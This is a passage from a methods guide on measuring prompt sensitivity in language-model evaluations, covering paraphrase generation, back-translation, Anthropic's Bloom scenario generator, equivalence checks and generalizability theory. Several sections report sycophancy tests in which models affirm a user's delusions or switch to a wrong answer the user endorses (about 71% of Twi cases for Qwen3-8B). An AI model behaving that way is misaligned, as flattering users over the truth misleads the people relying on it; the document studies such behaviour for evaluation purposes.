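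Running every combination lets researchers isolate the effect of one part by averaging over all the others. For the open model Mistral, the choice of phrasing alone still changed accuracy by 8%. A small sample of combinations loses some of this advantage. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, builds its prompts from five sentence frames, five aspects of a topic and five perspective words, and samples ten of the 125 combinations. Ten prompts are too few to show whether a frame's effect depends on the perspective word used with it. The aspects also change what the question is about, so differences in results across these prompts can't be attributed to wording alone.

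### Translating there and back

Back-translation translates a text into another language and then back into the original. Because languages differ in grammar and vocabulary, the wording usually changes. In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) used it on everyday questions, such as how long a delivery route through San Francisco would take. GPT-4o-mini translated each question into two languages in turn, chosen randomly from 15, and then back into English. At least one was always Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because these are especially distant from English.

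The same model then compared each result with the original and discarded those that made a different request. The researchers generated 500 versions of each question, and a program kept the 50 whose embeddings differed most from one another. This gives a varied set, but versions that have drifted in meaning also tend to have more distinct embeddings, so any that get past the check are more likely to be kept.

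The number of deliveries could not change in translation, because the question contained the placeholder {stops}, which the researchers replaced with 5, 25 or 60 afterwards. Ordinary text has no such protection. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an open translation model, after translating the film-review sentence into Chinese and back, produced "The film is only 84 minutes long, but it is not a one-shot." The translation kept the running time but lost the reviewer's point. "No glance" suggests that there is more to the film than its length, while "not a one-shot" sounds like a remark about how the crew filmed it. The same model also mistranslated the company name Tenaska as "Fish".

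Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but idioms, names and wordplay are still poorly suited to back-translation. *M-GATE* uses a round-trip test of translation quality on 100 English sentences with features that are often lost in translation.

Short labels are a problem even when the translation is correct. In *Clash of Languages*, only about 47% of phrases came back word for word, and a correct translation often came back as a synonym. If "positive" came back as "favourable", the scoring program for the film review would miss correct answers. A researcher can replace the labels with placeholders and restore the labels afterwards, but the translating model has to leave the placeholders unchanged. For *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o translate 1,200 prompts into six languages and told it to keep placeholders, headers and numbering. A program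 checked that each prompt had its required fields, and the researchers excluded prompts that still failed after three more attempts.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes an early finding that a bad translation of "tit for tat" could return to English intact. This is harmless for an evaluator who needs only the final English paraphrase, but it is a serious problem for anyone who also plans to use the foreign-language version.

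Kunievsky and Evans also tried a looser method, in which GPT-4o-mini played a survey participant who read a short scenario and wrote a question about it. This can produce natural phrasing, but the content of the question depends on the scenario. Their published list pairs the question about income tax with a scenario about a grocery budget and reverses the direction of a shipment from San Francisco to Chicago, so a model that followed these scenarios faithfully would not write the original questions.

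### Wordings and situations

The delivery experiment varied the situation as well as the wording. Each of the 50 wordings appeared with each of the three numbers of stops, and the tested model answered every combination 50 times, for 7,500 answers per question. Kunievsky and Evans could therefore split the variance in the answers by source. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of stops accounted for 48%, the wording for 8% and variation between repeated runs for 44%.

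A good model should change its answer when the number of stops changes from 5 to 60, but not when only the wording changes. *SCORE* (2026) makes the same distinction in testing models on natural hazards, where a paraphrase should get the same answer but a question about another hazard or place should get a different one. A model is not always at fault when the situation explains little of the variance in its answers. When Gemma 3 27B was asked about travel time to Sydney, the departure city explained only 1% of the variance and the wording 38%, but the journey takes about as long from all three cities used (Boston, New York and Paris).

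Averages over wordings and over situations answer different questions. Let $s(i, w)$ be the score on item $i$ under wording $w$. Paraphrasing, recombination and back-translation all produce new wordings $w_1, \dots, w_K$ of one item, and their average is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{wordings}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(i, w_k)$$

This estimates how the model does on item $i$ when the phrasing varies. If a generator writes a new scenario each time, the item changes together with the wording:

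$$\bar{s}_{\text{situations}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(i_j, w_j)$$

The average over the generated prompts estimates how often the model shows a behaviour in the kinds of situation the generator writes. An average of 60% could mean that the model shows the behaviour in 60% of runs in every situation, or that it always shows it in six situations out of ten and never in the other four. Because each situation has only one wording, the average also cannot show whether the model would have behaved differently in some of them under another phrasing.

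### Writing new scenarios with Bloom

For a tendency such as sycophancy, a developer often wants an average over situations, and writing enough of them by hand takes a long time. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that generates them. Its input is a "seed", a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, optional example conversations and settings. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe four stages, each carried out by a model. Their example behaviours include delusional sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's delusions instead of questioning them.

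1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any examples, and writes an account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the user, the tested model's standing instructions and any tools. One user might believe in telepathic contact with a pet.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and simulates any tools, in a conversation with the tested model. It adapts to the replies and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
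4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

By default, only the seed stays fixed between runs. Each run produces new scenarios, and the same scenario can lead to a different conversation. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to cite the seed with every result.

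A diversity setting controls how many separate scenarios the tests come from. With 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, the ideation model writes 10 scenarios, then perturbs each one four times to produce the other 40 tests. If the tested model responds the same way to all five versions of each scenario, the 50 tests provide little more information than 10 would.

These perturbations are not necessarily paraphrases. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation, lets evaluators choose the number of scenarios and the kinds of variation separately. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 tests. The "noise" variation changes a small detail, such as the user's name. The "emotional pressure" variation adds urgency or desperation, which might reasonably change how a model should respond, so averaging over calm and desperate users does not remove a wording effect.

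Bloom can also give every tested model the same prompts. For tests with a single question and answer, the researcher can have the ideation model write the exact text and the rollout model copy it word for word. An evaluator could then paraphrase each prompt, like any other test item, to measure wording variance as well. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as files that researchers can edit and reuse, but in longer conversations the file only instructs the model that plays the user, which still writes its own messages. Gupta and colleagues advise against relying on Bloom's automatic generation when test cases must differ by exactly one word, as they often must in a vignette study.

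### How the generating model shapes the test

Bloom's questions depend on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 each write 100 questions to test for political bias, and another model classified them. All four covered a similar spread of topics, but Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly asked about policy.

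The questions also depended on the generation settings. Including two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions. When the ideation model could consult the websites of the two main US parties, its questions became mostly neutral and focused on policy. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is unclear. It was negligible according to the report's main text, but according to the appendix, switching reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

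Two teams testing the same model for political bias could thus start from the same description and give it quite different questions. The experiment did not measure how much this would change the bias score. Gupta and colleagues did measure the effect on scores at the rollout stage. They had four models play the user in the same scenarios, both with an ordinary model and with one instructed to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the two models' scores differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points when the other three did.

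A model may also have an advantage on a test that it wrote. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) investigates this possibility, which it calls test-set self-bias. *Silencer* (2025) looks for the same bias and finds that some models are instead at a disadvantage on model-written benchmarks, so evaluators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Paraphrases carry a similar risk. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Lunardi and colleagues and was also one of the models they tested, so it may have performed better on its own phrasing. A second set of paraphrases from another model could have revealed such an advantage, which more paraphrases from GPT-4o mini would not have done.

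## Checking that a generated prompt still asks the same thing

Averaging over wordings makes sense only if every wording measures the same construct. Suppose a judge finds 90% of a chatbot's replies understandable, and 60% both understandable and engaging. An evaluator wants the first figure, but three of the ten generated prompts also ask about engagement. The average is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, which is wrong for both questions. In general, if a share $p$ of the wordings measures a property with the value $\varphi$ instead of the intended $\theta$, the average approaches

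$$(1-p)\,\theta + p\,\varphi$$

Adding more wordings of the same quality brings the average closer to this mixture, not to $\theta$.

Changing the construct a prompt measures can shift scores substantially. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model played an investor and compared pairs of business models. It gave nearly the same scores when asked which was "more likely to succeed" and which was "a better idea". When it was asked which was "better written", the scores moved by 12 to 13 points on identical inputs. The difference between "better written" and "more likely to succeed" is obvious when the questions are side by side, but a similar change is much easier to miss in a batch of 200 generated prompts.

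### What may change and what may not

A usable rule is to preserve the five things that *Hidden Measurement Error* requires wordings to share and vary only features irrelevant to the construct. The table applies this rule to a judge prompt that shows a conversation and asks for a yes or no answer to "Is the response understandable?"

| What stays fixed | A change that would break the rule |
|---|---|
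| Task or rubric | Asking whether the response is understandable and engaging |
| Inserted content | Showing the judge only the last turn of the conversation |
| Answer format | Asking for a score from 1 to 5 |
| Reasoning mode | Telling the judge to explain its view before answering |
| Scoring | Counting "mostly" as a yes |

Generated prompts can vary in the role given to the judge, the order of the instructions, the sentence structure and the level of formality. "Can a reader understand the response?" is an acceptable paraphrase. "Is the response clear and useful?" adds a criterion, because a reply can be clear but useless. Subasic and colleagues' version, "clear and easy to comprehend", makes a smaller addition. It arguably sets a higher bar than "understandable", since a good explanation of a tax rule may be understandable without being easy.

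*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on grading language learners' writing with models, calls a paraphrase that adds a criterion "a different instrument, not a different prompt". Kishore advises researchers to settle the rubric before they write any paraphrases. Kishore also warns against the opposite mistake of using nearly identical paraphrases, which hide wording variance because they barely test the wording.

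Kishore lets the output format vary. Keeping it fixed is safer, because the scoring program may miss correct answers in a new format, as in the *Frankenstein* example. Evaluators interested in formats can test them separately.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as minor variations of one judge prompt, but a rewritten sentence or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own validation. By this standard, averaging over most synthetic prompts would take a good deal of extra work. The standard also assumes that synonyms make little difference, although they did more damage than rearranged sentences in Kostić and colleagues' exam questions.

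### Embedding similarity

The cheapest check treats the embeddings of the two texts as vectors $u$ and $v$ and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two prompts' embedding vectors point in the same direction. Evaluators often accept a rewording if it scores above a threshold such as 0.8.

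This check can fail because its score depends heavily on shared words. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words. The table compares an invented instruction, "The nurse must call the doctor today if the patient takes more than two tablets," with four rewordings. It gives the overlap for each, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

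| Rewording | What changed | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse must not call the doctor today if the patient takes more than two tablets. | Negation | 93% |
| The nurse must call the doctor today if the patient takes more than ten tablets. | Quantity | 86% |
| The nurse must call the doctor eventually if the patient takes more than two tablets. | Urgency | 86% |
| When a patient swallows over two tablets, the nurse has to phone a physician today. | Wording only | 29% |

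Only the last version keeps the meaning, and it shares by far the fewest words with the original.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that embedding similarity can fail in the same way as word overlap. Frias audited a working system's filter, which was meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged none of 56 such rewrites. One of them, with a similarity of 0.96, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about trial participants with chest tightness.

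The filter flagged only pairs that scored below 0.60, and all 56 scored above 0.83. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, within the range of the harmful ones. The scores were least useful for changes from "must" to "should" and for changed quantities or units.

Frias's test sets were small and had one annotator, and the 56 rewrites came from a single system. Some other embedding models were much better at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same number of words with the original. But no single threshold worked well for them on texts with different amounts of word overlap.

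Long prompts could make the problem worse, because one changed word makes up less of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

An evaluator can still use word overlap or embeddings to find near-duplicates, because a high similarity score is good evidence that two prompts use similar words. It is weak evidence that they ask the same thing.

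### Ratings by models

A model can also compare the two texts directly. An entailment model, for example, estimates whether one text must be true if another is. The check needs to run in both directions. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, discusses the sentences "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". The first implies the second, but a listener who has never met the dog cannot infer its breed from the second. Checking only whether the original implies the paraphrase would therefore accept a paraphrase that had lost a detail.

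In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined several checks on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. They first discarded paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and an entailment model checked whether each of the two implied the other. People later compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result of these checks for 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset.

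GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases, so it may have missed the same distinction both times. This is less of a concern because Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a stricter panel of judges. The entailment step is less reassuring, because when Frias replaced the failed filter with an entailment model, it did well on the first set of texts but was close to chance on a second set from a separate writing session.

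Whether a pass rate of 96% is good enough depends on the size of the effect being measured. Suppose a model changes its answer on 10% of paraphrases, and 4% of the paraphrases ask a different question. Faulty paraphrases could then cause up to four of those ten percentage points. The evaluator could still conclude that the model is sensitive to wording, but not how sensitive it is. If the model changed its answer on only 5% of paraphrases, faulty paraphrases could cause up to four of the five points.

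### Ratings by people and expert review

People can catch errors that models share, but high agreement figures need careful interpretation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), human raters agreed with an automatic check on about 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. The aim was to validate rewordings that the check had kept, so a rater who always answered "yes" would have scored very well. The figure also does not measure whether two people would agree with each other.

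Researchers can test raters by planting bad pairs among the good ones. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in four languages, native speakers each judged 100 sentence pairs, including ten deliberately mismatched pairs and ten that had failed the automatic checks. If a rater accepts the mismatched pairs, that rater's other approvals are weak evidence that those pairs match.

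What raters are asked also matters, because a rating of overall similarity can hide one important change among many unimportant ones. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a stricter rule, under which raters accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change a key entity, relation or condition, or the intent behind the question.

Only an expert would catch some errors. A general reader might well accept "Ladder of necessities" in the Maslow question. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection begins.

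Reviewers with specialist knowledge can still disagree. In *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026), native speakers of six African languages reviewed 36 templates for a user's follow-up message. Two separate reviews of each template agreed on whether to accept or revise it for 29 of the 36, but for only two of the six in Yoruba. Some disagreements were about grammar, but others were about how strongly a sentence endorsed an answer, which was what the study varied. The team settled each disagreement before running the models.

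### Two readings of "Prompt Lottery"

Subasic and colleagues' judge prompts passed several of these checks. Claude 3 Opus wrote four new versions of each original prompt, and human annotators reviewed them. The average embedding similarity was 0.93. Three models rated the pairs as 79% to 84% similar, and people rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task. Yet the resulting verdicts agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.40 in the paper's results table and 0.24 in its text.

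One explanation is that the judges are unstable. The same five prompts about whether a reply is understandable produced a kappa of 0.15 with the judge Kimi-K2.5 and 0.60 with GPT-oss-120B. Differences between the prompts cannot explain that gap on their own, because both judges received the same ones. People were also steadier, with a kappa of 0.80 when Subasic and colleagues hired ten annotators to grade replies using reworded instructions.

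The other explanation is that the checks were not sensitive enough, and some of the published prompts support it. Five versions ask the judge to rate a reply's overall quality from 1 to 10. The first lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The third lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and the fourth lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A judge that follows its instructions should give a clear but inaccurate reply a lower score under the third version than under the fourth. Kappa for this group was 0.28.

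Kappa averaged 0.69 when all five versions stated the same criterion, which was whether the evidence supports an answer. But it was only 0.47 for prompts about whether an answer is correct, even though those versions also had closely matching criteria. Extra criteria therefore explain some of the disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from the judges.

The prompts labelled as the user study's all ask how much of a reference answer's information a reply conveys. If the annotators used only these prompts, their kappa of 0.80 doesn't show how people would have handled the quality prompts. Models answering nearly the same question reached 0.39, which still suggests that the models are unstable judges. Part of the gap between models and people could come from the scale, because one version describes a score of 3 as "moderate overlap" and another as about half of the information.

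The human rating of 76 should have been a warning. The raters agreed well with one another (kappa 0.78), so the 24-point shortfall probably reflects real differences between the prompts. Subasic and colleagues also found that more similar prompts did not produce more similar verdicts, but this was a weak test because nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95.

### A reworded sycophancy test in Twi

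The same uncertainty arises when the reworded text is part of the item. Awuni and colleagues gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in African languages. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user endorsed a wrong option, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched to it. In Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong option in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%). With a paraphrase of the user's message, it did so in two (4.2%).

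Awuni and colleagues take this as evidence that a seemingly related wording can produce "a qualitatively different measurement", not as a successful replication. This is plausible, since a small change in Twi could turn a firm claim into a mild suggestion. But the numbers would look the same if the two messages were equally firm and the model was extremely sensitive to wording. The native-speaker review covered templates for two other conditions, so it does not show which explanation is right.

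Another of their experiments tested adding one instruction, in English, to verify the question independently before answering. When the user only suggested the wrong option, the instruction reduced the share of answers in which models adopted it from 54.1% to 26.8%. When the user stated that the option was correct, the share fell only from 74.7% to 67.0%. In a sycophancy test, such a line changes the task, and by different amounts in different conditions, even though an evaluator could easily regard it as harmless padding.

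### Testing a measure with deliberate edits

Comparing texts can show that two prompts look equivalent. A stronger test is to change the property of interest on purpose and see whether the measured score changes as predicted. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, did this for a measure of how people phrase requests for advice. They had a model tag features of 16,447 real prompts, then used statistical analysis to reduce these features to six scores. They named each score for what seemed to drive it, including "density", which is roughly how much a user asks for per word.

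To test the names, the team specified eight kinds of edit and wrote down what each should do. A separate model then produced 180 minimal pairs, each containing a prompt and a version edited in one intended respect. The team gave this model plain descriptions of the properties but not the statistical results, so it could not tailor its edits to those results. Every kind of edit had to move the intended score in the predicted direction, move no other score further, and keep the other scores within a set limit.

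Twenty of the 24 criteria held. Padding a prompt with filler lowered its density by 2.12 standard deviations, and adding personal background raised the score for self-disclosure by 0.84. When the model tagged the same prompts a second time, the scores changed by only 0.03 to 0.14 on average, so run-to-run noise cannot explain these effects.

One failed prediction showed that Baek and colleagues had misnamed a score. They had named it after soft or unsettled requirements and expected hedged language to raise it. The edits did make the prompts more tentative, but the score fell by 0.79. Another edit added short requirements to increase density, but it also added words, so the ratio barely moved and they declared the test invalid. In a second round, they added the padding test and a matching compression test, with new predictions fixed in advance.

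An evaluator could test judge prompts in a similar way. If the prompt asks whether a reply is understandable, the evaluator could scramble the sentences of some replies and, as a separate edit, remove interesting details without making the replies harder to follow. Under every wording, scrambling should lower the share of "yes" verdicts, while removing details should leave it unchanged. If the duller replies do worse under one wording, that wording may have introduced a criterion about engagement. Having people grade the same replies under the same wording would help show whether the fault lies in the prompt or the judge.

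### Choosing wordings without hiding the effect

Rejecting a paraphrase because the tested model answers it differently is circular, since it removes the prompt sensitivity that the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a model scores 62% under the original wording and 50%, 58%, 66% and 74% under four valid paraphrases. If the evaluator discards every paraphrase whose score differs from the original's by more than five points, only those scoring 58% and 66% remain. The range shrinks from 24 points to 8, and the model looks much more robust than it is. The paraphrases average 62% either way, so the average does not reveal the problem.

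Filtering with other models reduces the problem but may not remove it. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates altered versions of school mathematics problems and filters them partly by whether a set of held-out models answer unanimously. Agreement can help confirm that a new problem has a clear answer. But if models tend to have trouble with the same phrasings, such a filter will also remove valid wordings that the tested model would have had trouble with.

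A researcher can make the same mistake by inspecting only the surprising results. After a drop from 70.8% to 4.2%, a researcher would naturally look hard for a reason why the Twi paraphrase differs. Had the rate fallen only to 69%, probably nobody would have examined the wording so closely, even if it contained the same flaw. Awuni and colleagues reported the 4.2% result instead of dropping it.

The remedy is to decide which prompts to accept before seeing any results. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that three annotators judged 328 pairs, a 5% sample of the dataset, before any agent ran. The annotators came from the researchers' own group, so it mattered that their instructions did not reveal which answer would favour the benchmark. They found that 319 of the pairs kept the original task.

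The evaluator writes down a rule for which rewordings are allowed, generates the prompts, and has raters judge them by their text alone. The accepted list is then final, and the evaluator runs and reports every prompt on it. Tests with deliberate edits rely on a model's answers, so they need their own set of items and a pass mark chosen in advance. If an accepted wording later turns out to contain a mistake, the evaluator first checks the wordings with unremarkable scores for the same mistake, and can then report the results with and without the faulty wording.

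## What averaging over wordings removes and what it leaves

How much error averaging removes depends on how closely the wordings resemble one another, and some errors remain however many wordings the evaluator adds.

### The parts of a score

Let $s_{iwr}$ be the score on item $i$ under wording $w$ in run $r$. It has four parts:

$$s_{iwr} = t_i + b_w + c_{iw} + e_{iwr}$$

The true value $t_i$ is the item's average score over all acceptable wordings and unlimited runs. The observed score also includes a wording effect $b_w$ that is the same for every item, an item-by-wording effect $c_{iw}$, and run-to-run noise $e_{iwr}$. Suppose an item's true value is 70%, the wording effect is +4 points, and the item-by-wording effect is −6 points. The expected score under that wording is 68%. If the model answers correctly in a single run, it scores 100%, and the remaining 32 points are noise.

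Because $t_i$ is already an average over all wordings, the wording effects average zero over that whole population. A sample of $V$ wordings will miss zero by some amount. If their effects are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$, the variances add, and dividing the sum by $V$ divides its variance by $V^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{b_1 + \dots + b_V}{V}\right) = \frac{V\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V^2} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}$$

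If single wordings typically miss by 4 points, an average over four wordings typically misses by 2, and an average over 16 by 1.

In a crossed design with $N$ fixed items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each combination, the error variance of the test average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

If the items are themselves a sample from a larger pool, the evaluator adds $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}/N$.

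Adding items does not reduce the error from wording. Suppose the wording effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, and all other errors on a 1,000-item test contribute a standard error of 1.3 points. With one wording, the total standard error is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 3.3$ points. Using ten times as many items would lower it only to about 3.0, whereas using ten independent wordings of the original items would lower it to about 1.6 or less.

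An evaluator who calculates the margin of error from the items alone would report 1.3 points for the smaller test and 0.4 for the larger one, so the reported margin becomes more misleading as the test grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* finds this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the data grew.

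This problem mainly concerns wrappers and judge instructions. The effects of rewording individual items can cancel out over a long test, but not if the rewording changes all the items in a similar way, as may have happened in Lunardi and colleagues' experiment.

### When the wordings are related

Suppose the effects of any two wordings have correlation $r$. The sum of $V$ effects then has $V$ variances and $V(V-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$, so the variance of the average is

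$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V^2}\bigl[V + V(V-1)r\bigr] = \sigma^2_{\text{wording}}\left[r + \frac{1-r}{V}\right]$$

The part multiplied by $r$ does not shrink as $V$ grows. The average is only as precise as an average over this many independent wordings:

$$V_{\text{eff}} = \frac{V}{1 + (V-1)r}$$

| Wordings run | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
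| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

Paraphrases by one model could be correlated because they share features that affect the score, such as a polite tone or putting the answer format last. If $g$ is the effect of these shared features and $d_w$ is the rest of each wording's effect, then $b_w = g + d_w$. The correlation is the fraction of the variance that comes from $g$, $r = \sigma^2_g / (\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_d)$.

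An evaluator who uses only one generating model cannot detect $g$, because it shifts the scores on all the paraphrases by the same amount. Suppose wording effects have a standard deviation of 4 points over all acceptable wordings, and $r$ is 0.5. The variance of 16 then splits into 8 for the shared part and 8 for the rest. With 20 paraphrases from one model, the evaluator observes a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, divides it by $\sqrt{20}$ and reports a standard error of 0.6. The true standard error is $\sqrt{8 + 8/20} \approx 2.9$.

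Five paraphrases from each of four models would reduce the error to $\sqrt{8/4 + 8/20} \approx 1.5$ points with the same number of prompts. This assumes that the effects shared by each model's paraphrases are independent across models, which is probably too optimistic.

The same formula applies when an evaluator counts paraphrases as separate test items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks often contain families of prompts built from one template. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the benchmark carries only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, used the same 350 prompts across models and conditions. The measured correlation within a prompt was 0.171, so the 8,830 responses carried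 about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The original confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, although the main effects remained in a corrected analysis.

### How alike generated wordings are

Evidence about the correlation between generated wordings is mostly indirect. The most useful comparison comes from Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*. They asked 15 experienced researchers and 15 language models, all given the same guidelines, to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Removing unusable prompts left 12 writers in each group. The models' prompts used a narrower vocabulary and led to more similar judgments than the researchers' prompts.

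With GPT-4o as the judge and a yes/no format, agreement with human labels averaged a kappa of 0.43 under the model-written prompts (standard deviation about 0.05) and 0.27 under the human-written ones (about 0.31). An evaluator who kept adding model-written prompts would therefore grow more confident in an average near 0.43 without learning that human-written prompts gave a much lower one. On a four-level relevance scale, however, both groups of prompts averaged 0.215.

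The small spread under model-written prompts may not be a defect, because the models may simply have written clearer instructions. The standard deviation under human-written prompts, 0.31, is so large that a few of those prompts probably failed almost completely. But the spread was small even though each model-written prompt came from a different model, so using several generators may not make wordings independent.

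Different words can also make a set look more varied than it is. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models' feedback on essays with feedback from people. The models' comments were more alike, with embedding similarity 27–50% higher, and the gap grew to 48–59% after the researchers masked superficial variation. Writing feedback is a different task from paraphrasing, but paraphrases could likewise change the vocabulary in every version while keeping the same order of ideas.

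In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 open-ended prompts, and 42 models answered them all. The average similarity between answers to different paraphrases was only 0.04 lower than between repeated answers to one prompt. Either wording matters little for such prompts, or GPT-4.1's paraphrases were too alike to show its effect.

A second generator can help separate these explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores written descriptions of what individual features inside a model respond to. Feature rankings were more stable when Gemini Flash paraphrased the descriptions than when GPT-4o-mini did, so the apparent effect of wording depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. Janeiro and colleagues repeated their analysis of answer options with paraphrases by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. Their method reduced the false gap between models in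 all three cases, which is good evidence that the result did not depend on one model's style.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have long had to separate differences between students from differences between examiners. Generalizability theory is used to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then predict how dependable an average would be under another design. Kishore applies the theory to language models that grade learners' English.

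In the worked example, 120 learners each write a request to a professor for an extension. Three models rate every request from 0 to 5 under four wordings of one rubric, with five runs of each combination, for 7,200 ratings. Kishore simulated these data from chosen variances, so the example demonstrates the method and provides no evidence about real models. The estimated components were:

| Source of variance | Component |
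|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Some wordings are stricter | 0.053 |
| Some models are stricter | 0.077 |
| Wordings disagree about particular requests | 0.052 |
| Models disagree about particular requests | 0.154 |
| A wording's strictness depends on the model | 0.009 |
| Disagreement specific to a request, wording and model | 0.072 |
| Run-to-run noise and other error | 0.108 |

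Which of these count as error depends on how the researcher will use the ratings. A wording that lowers every rating by half a point does not affect who ranks highest, but it can make learners fail a fixed pass mark. For ranking, the error therefore includes only disagreements about particular requests and run-to-run noise. With $n_w$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, it is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{0.052}{n_w} + \frac{0.154}{n_m} + \frac{0.072}{n_w n_m} + \frac{0.108}{n_w n_m n_r}$$

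The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences, $1.089 / (1.089 + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})$. With one wording, one model and one run, the error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so the coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Five runs reduce only the last error term, to 0.022, and raise the coefficient to 0.78. Four wordings with one run each reduce every error term except the 0.154 and raise the coefficient to 0.84.

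For absolute scores, the dependability coefficient also counts differences in strictness as error. This adds $0.053/n_w + 0.077/n_m + 0.009/(n_w n_m)$ to the error variance, so the coefficient is always lower here.

| Wordings × models × runs | Error variance for ranking | Coefficient for ranking | Coefficient for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.386 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 0.300 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
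| 4 × 1 × 1 | 0.212 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 0.072 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Averaging over more wordings cannot remove one model's idiosyncratic judgments. With a single model and unlimited wordings, the 0.154 from those judgments would remain, and the ranking coefficient would stop at 1.089/1.243, or 0.88. Using two models with two wordings each gives the same coefficient in four calls.

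The usual check, which repeats one prompt with one model, gave a median reliability of 0.93 in Kishore's example. The figure is so high because the check counts any consistent effect of that wording or model as a real difference between requests. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes a small pilot in which a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score in both runs. With identical scores, reliability would have been 1 however bad the judge was.

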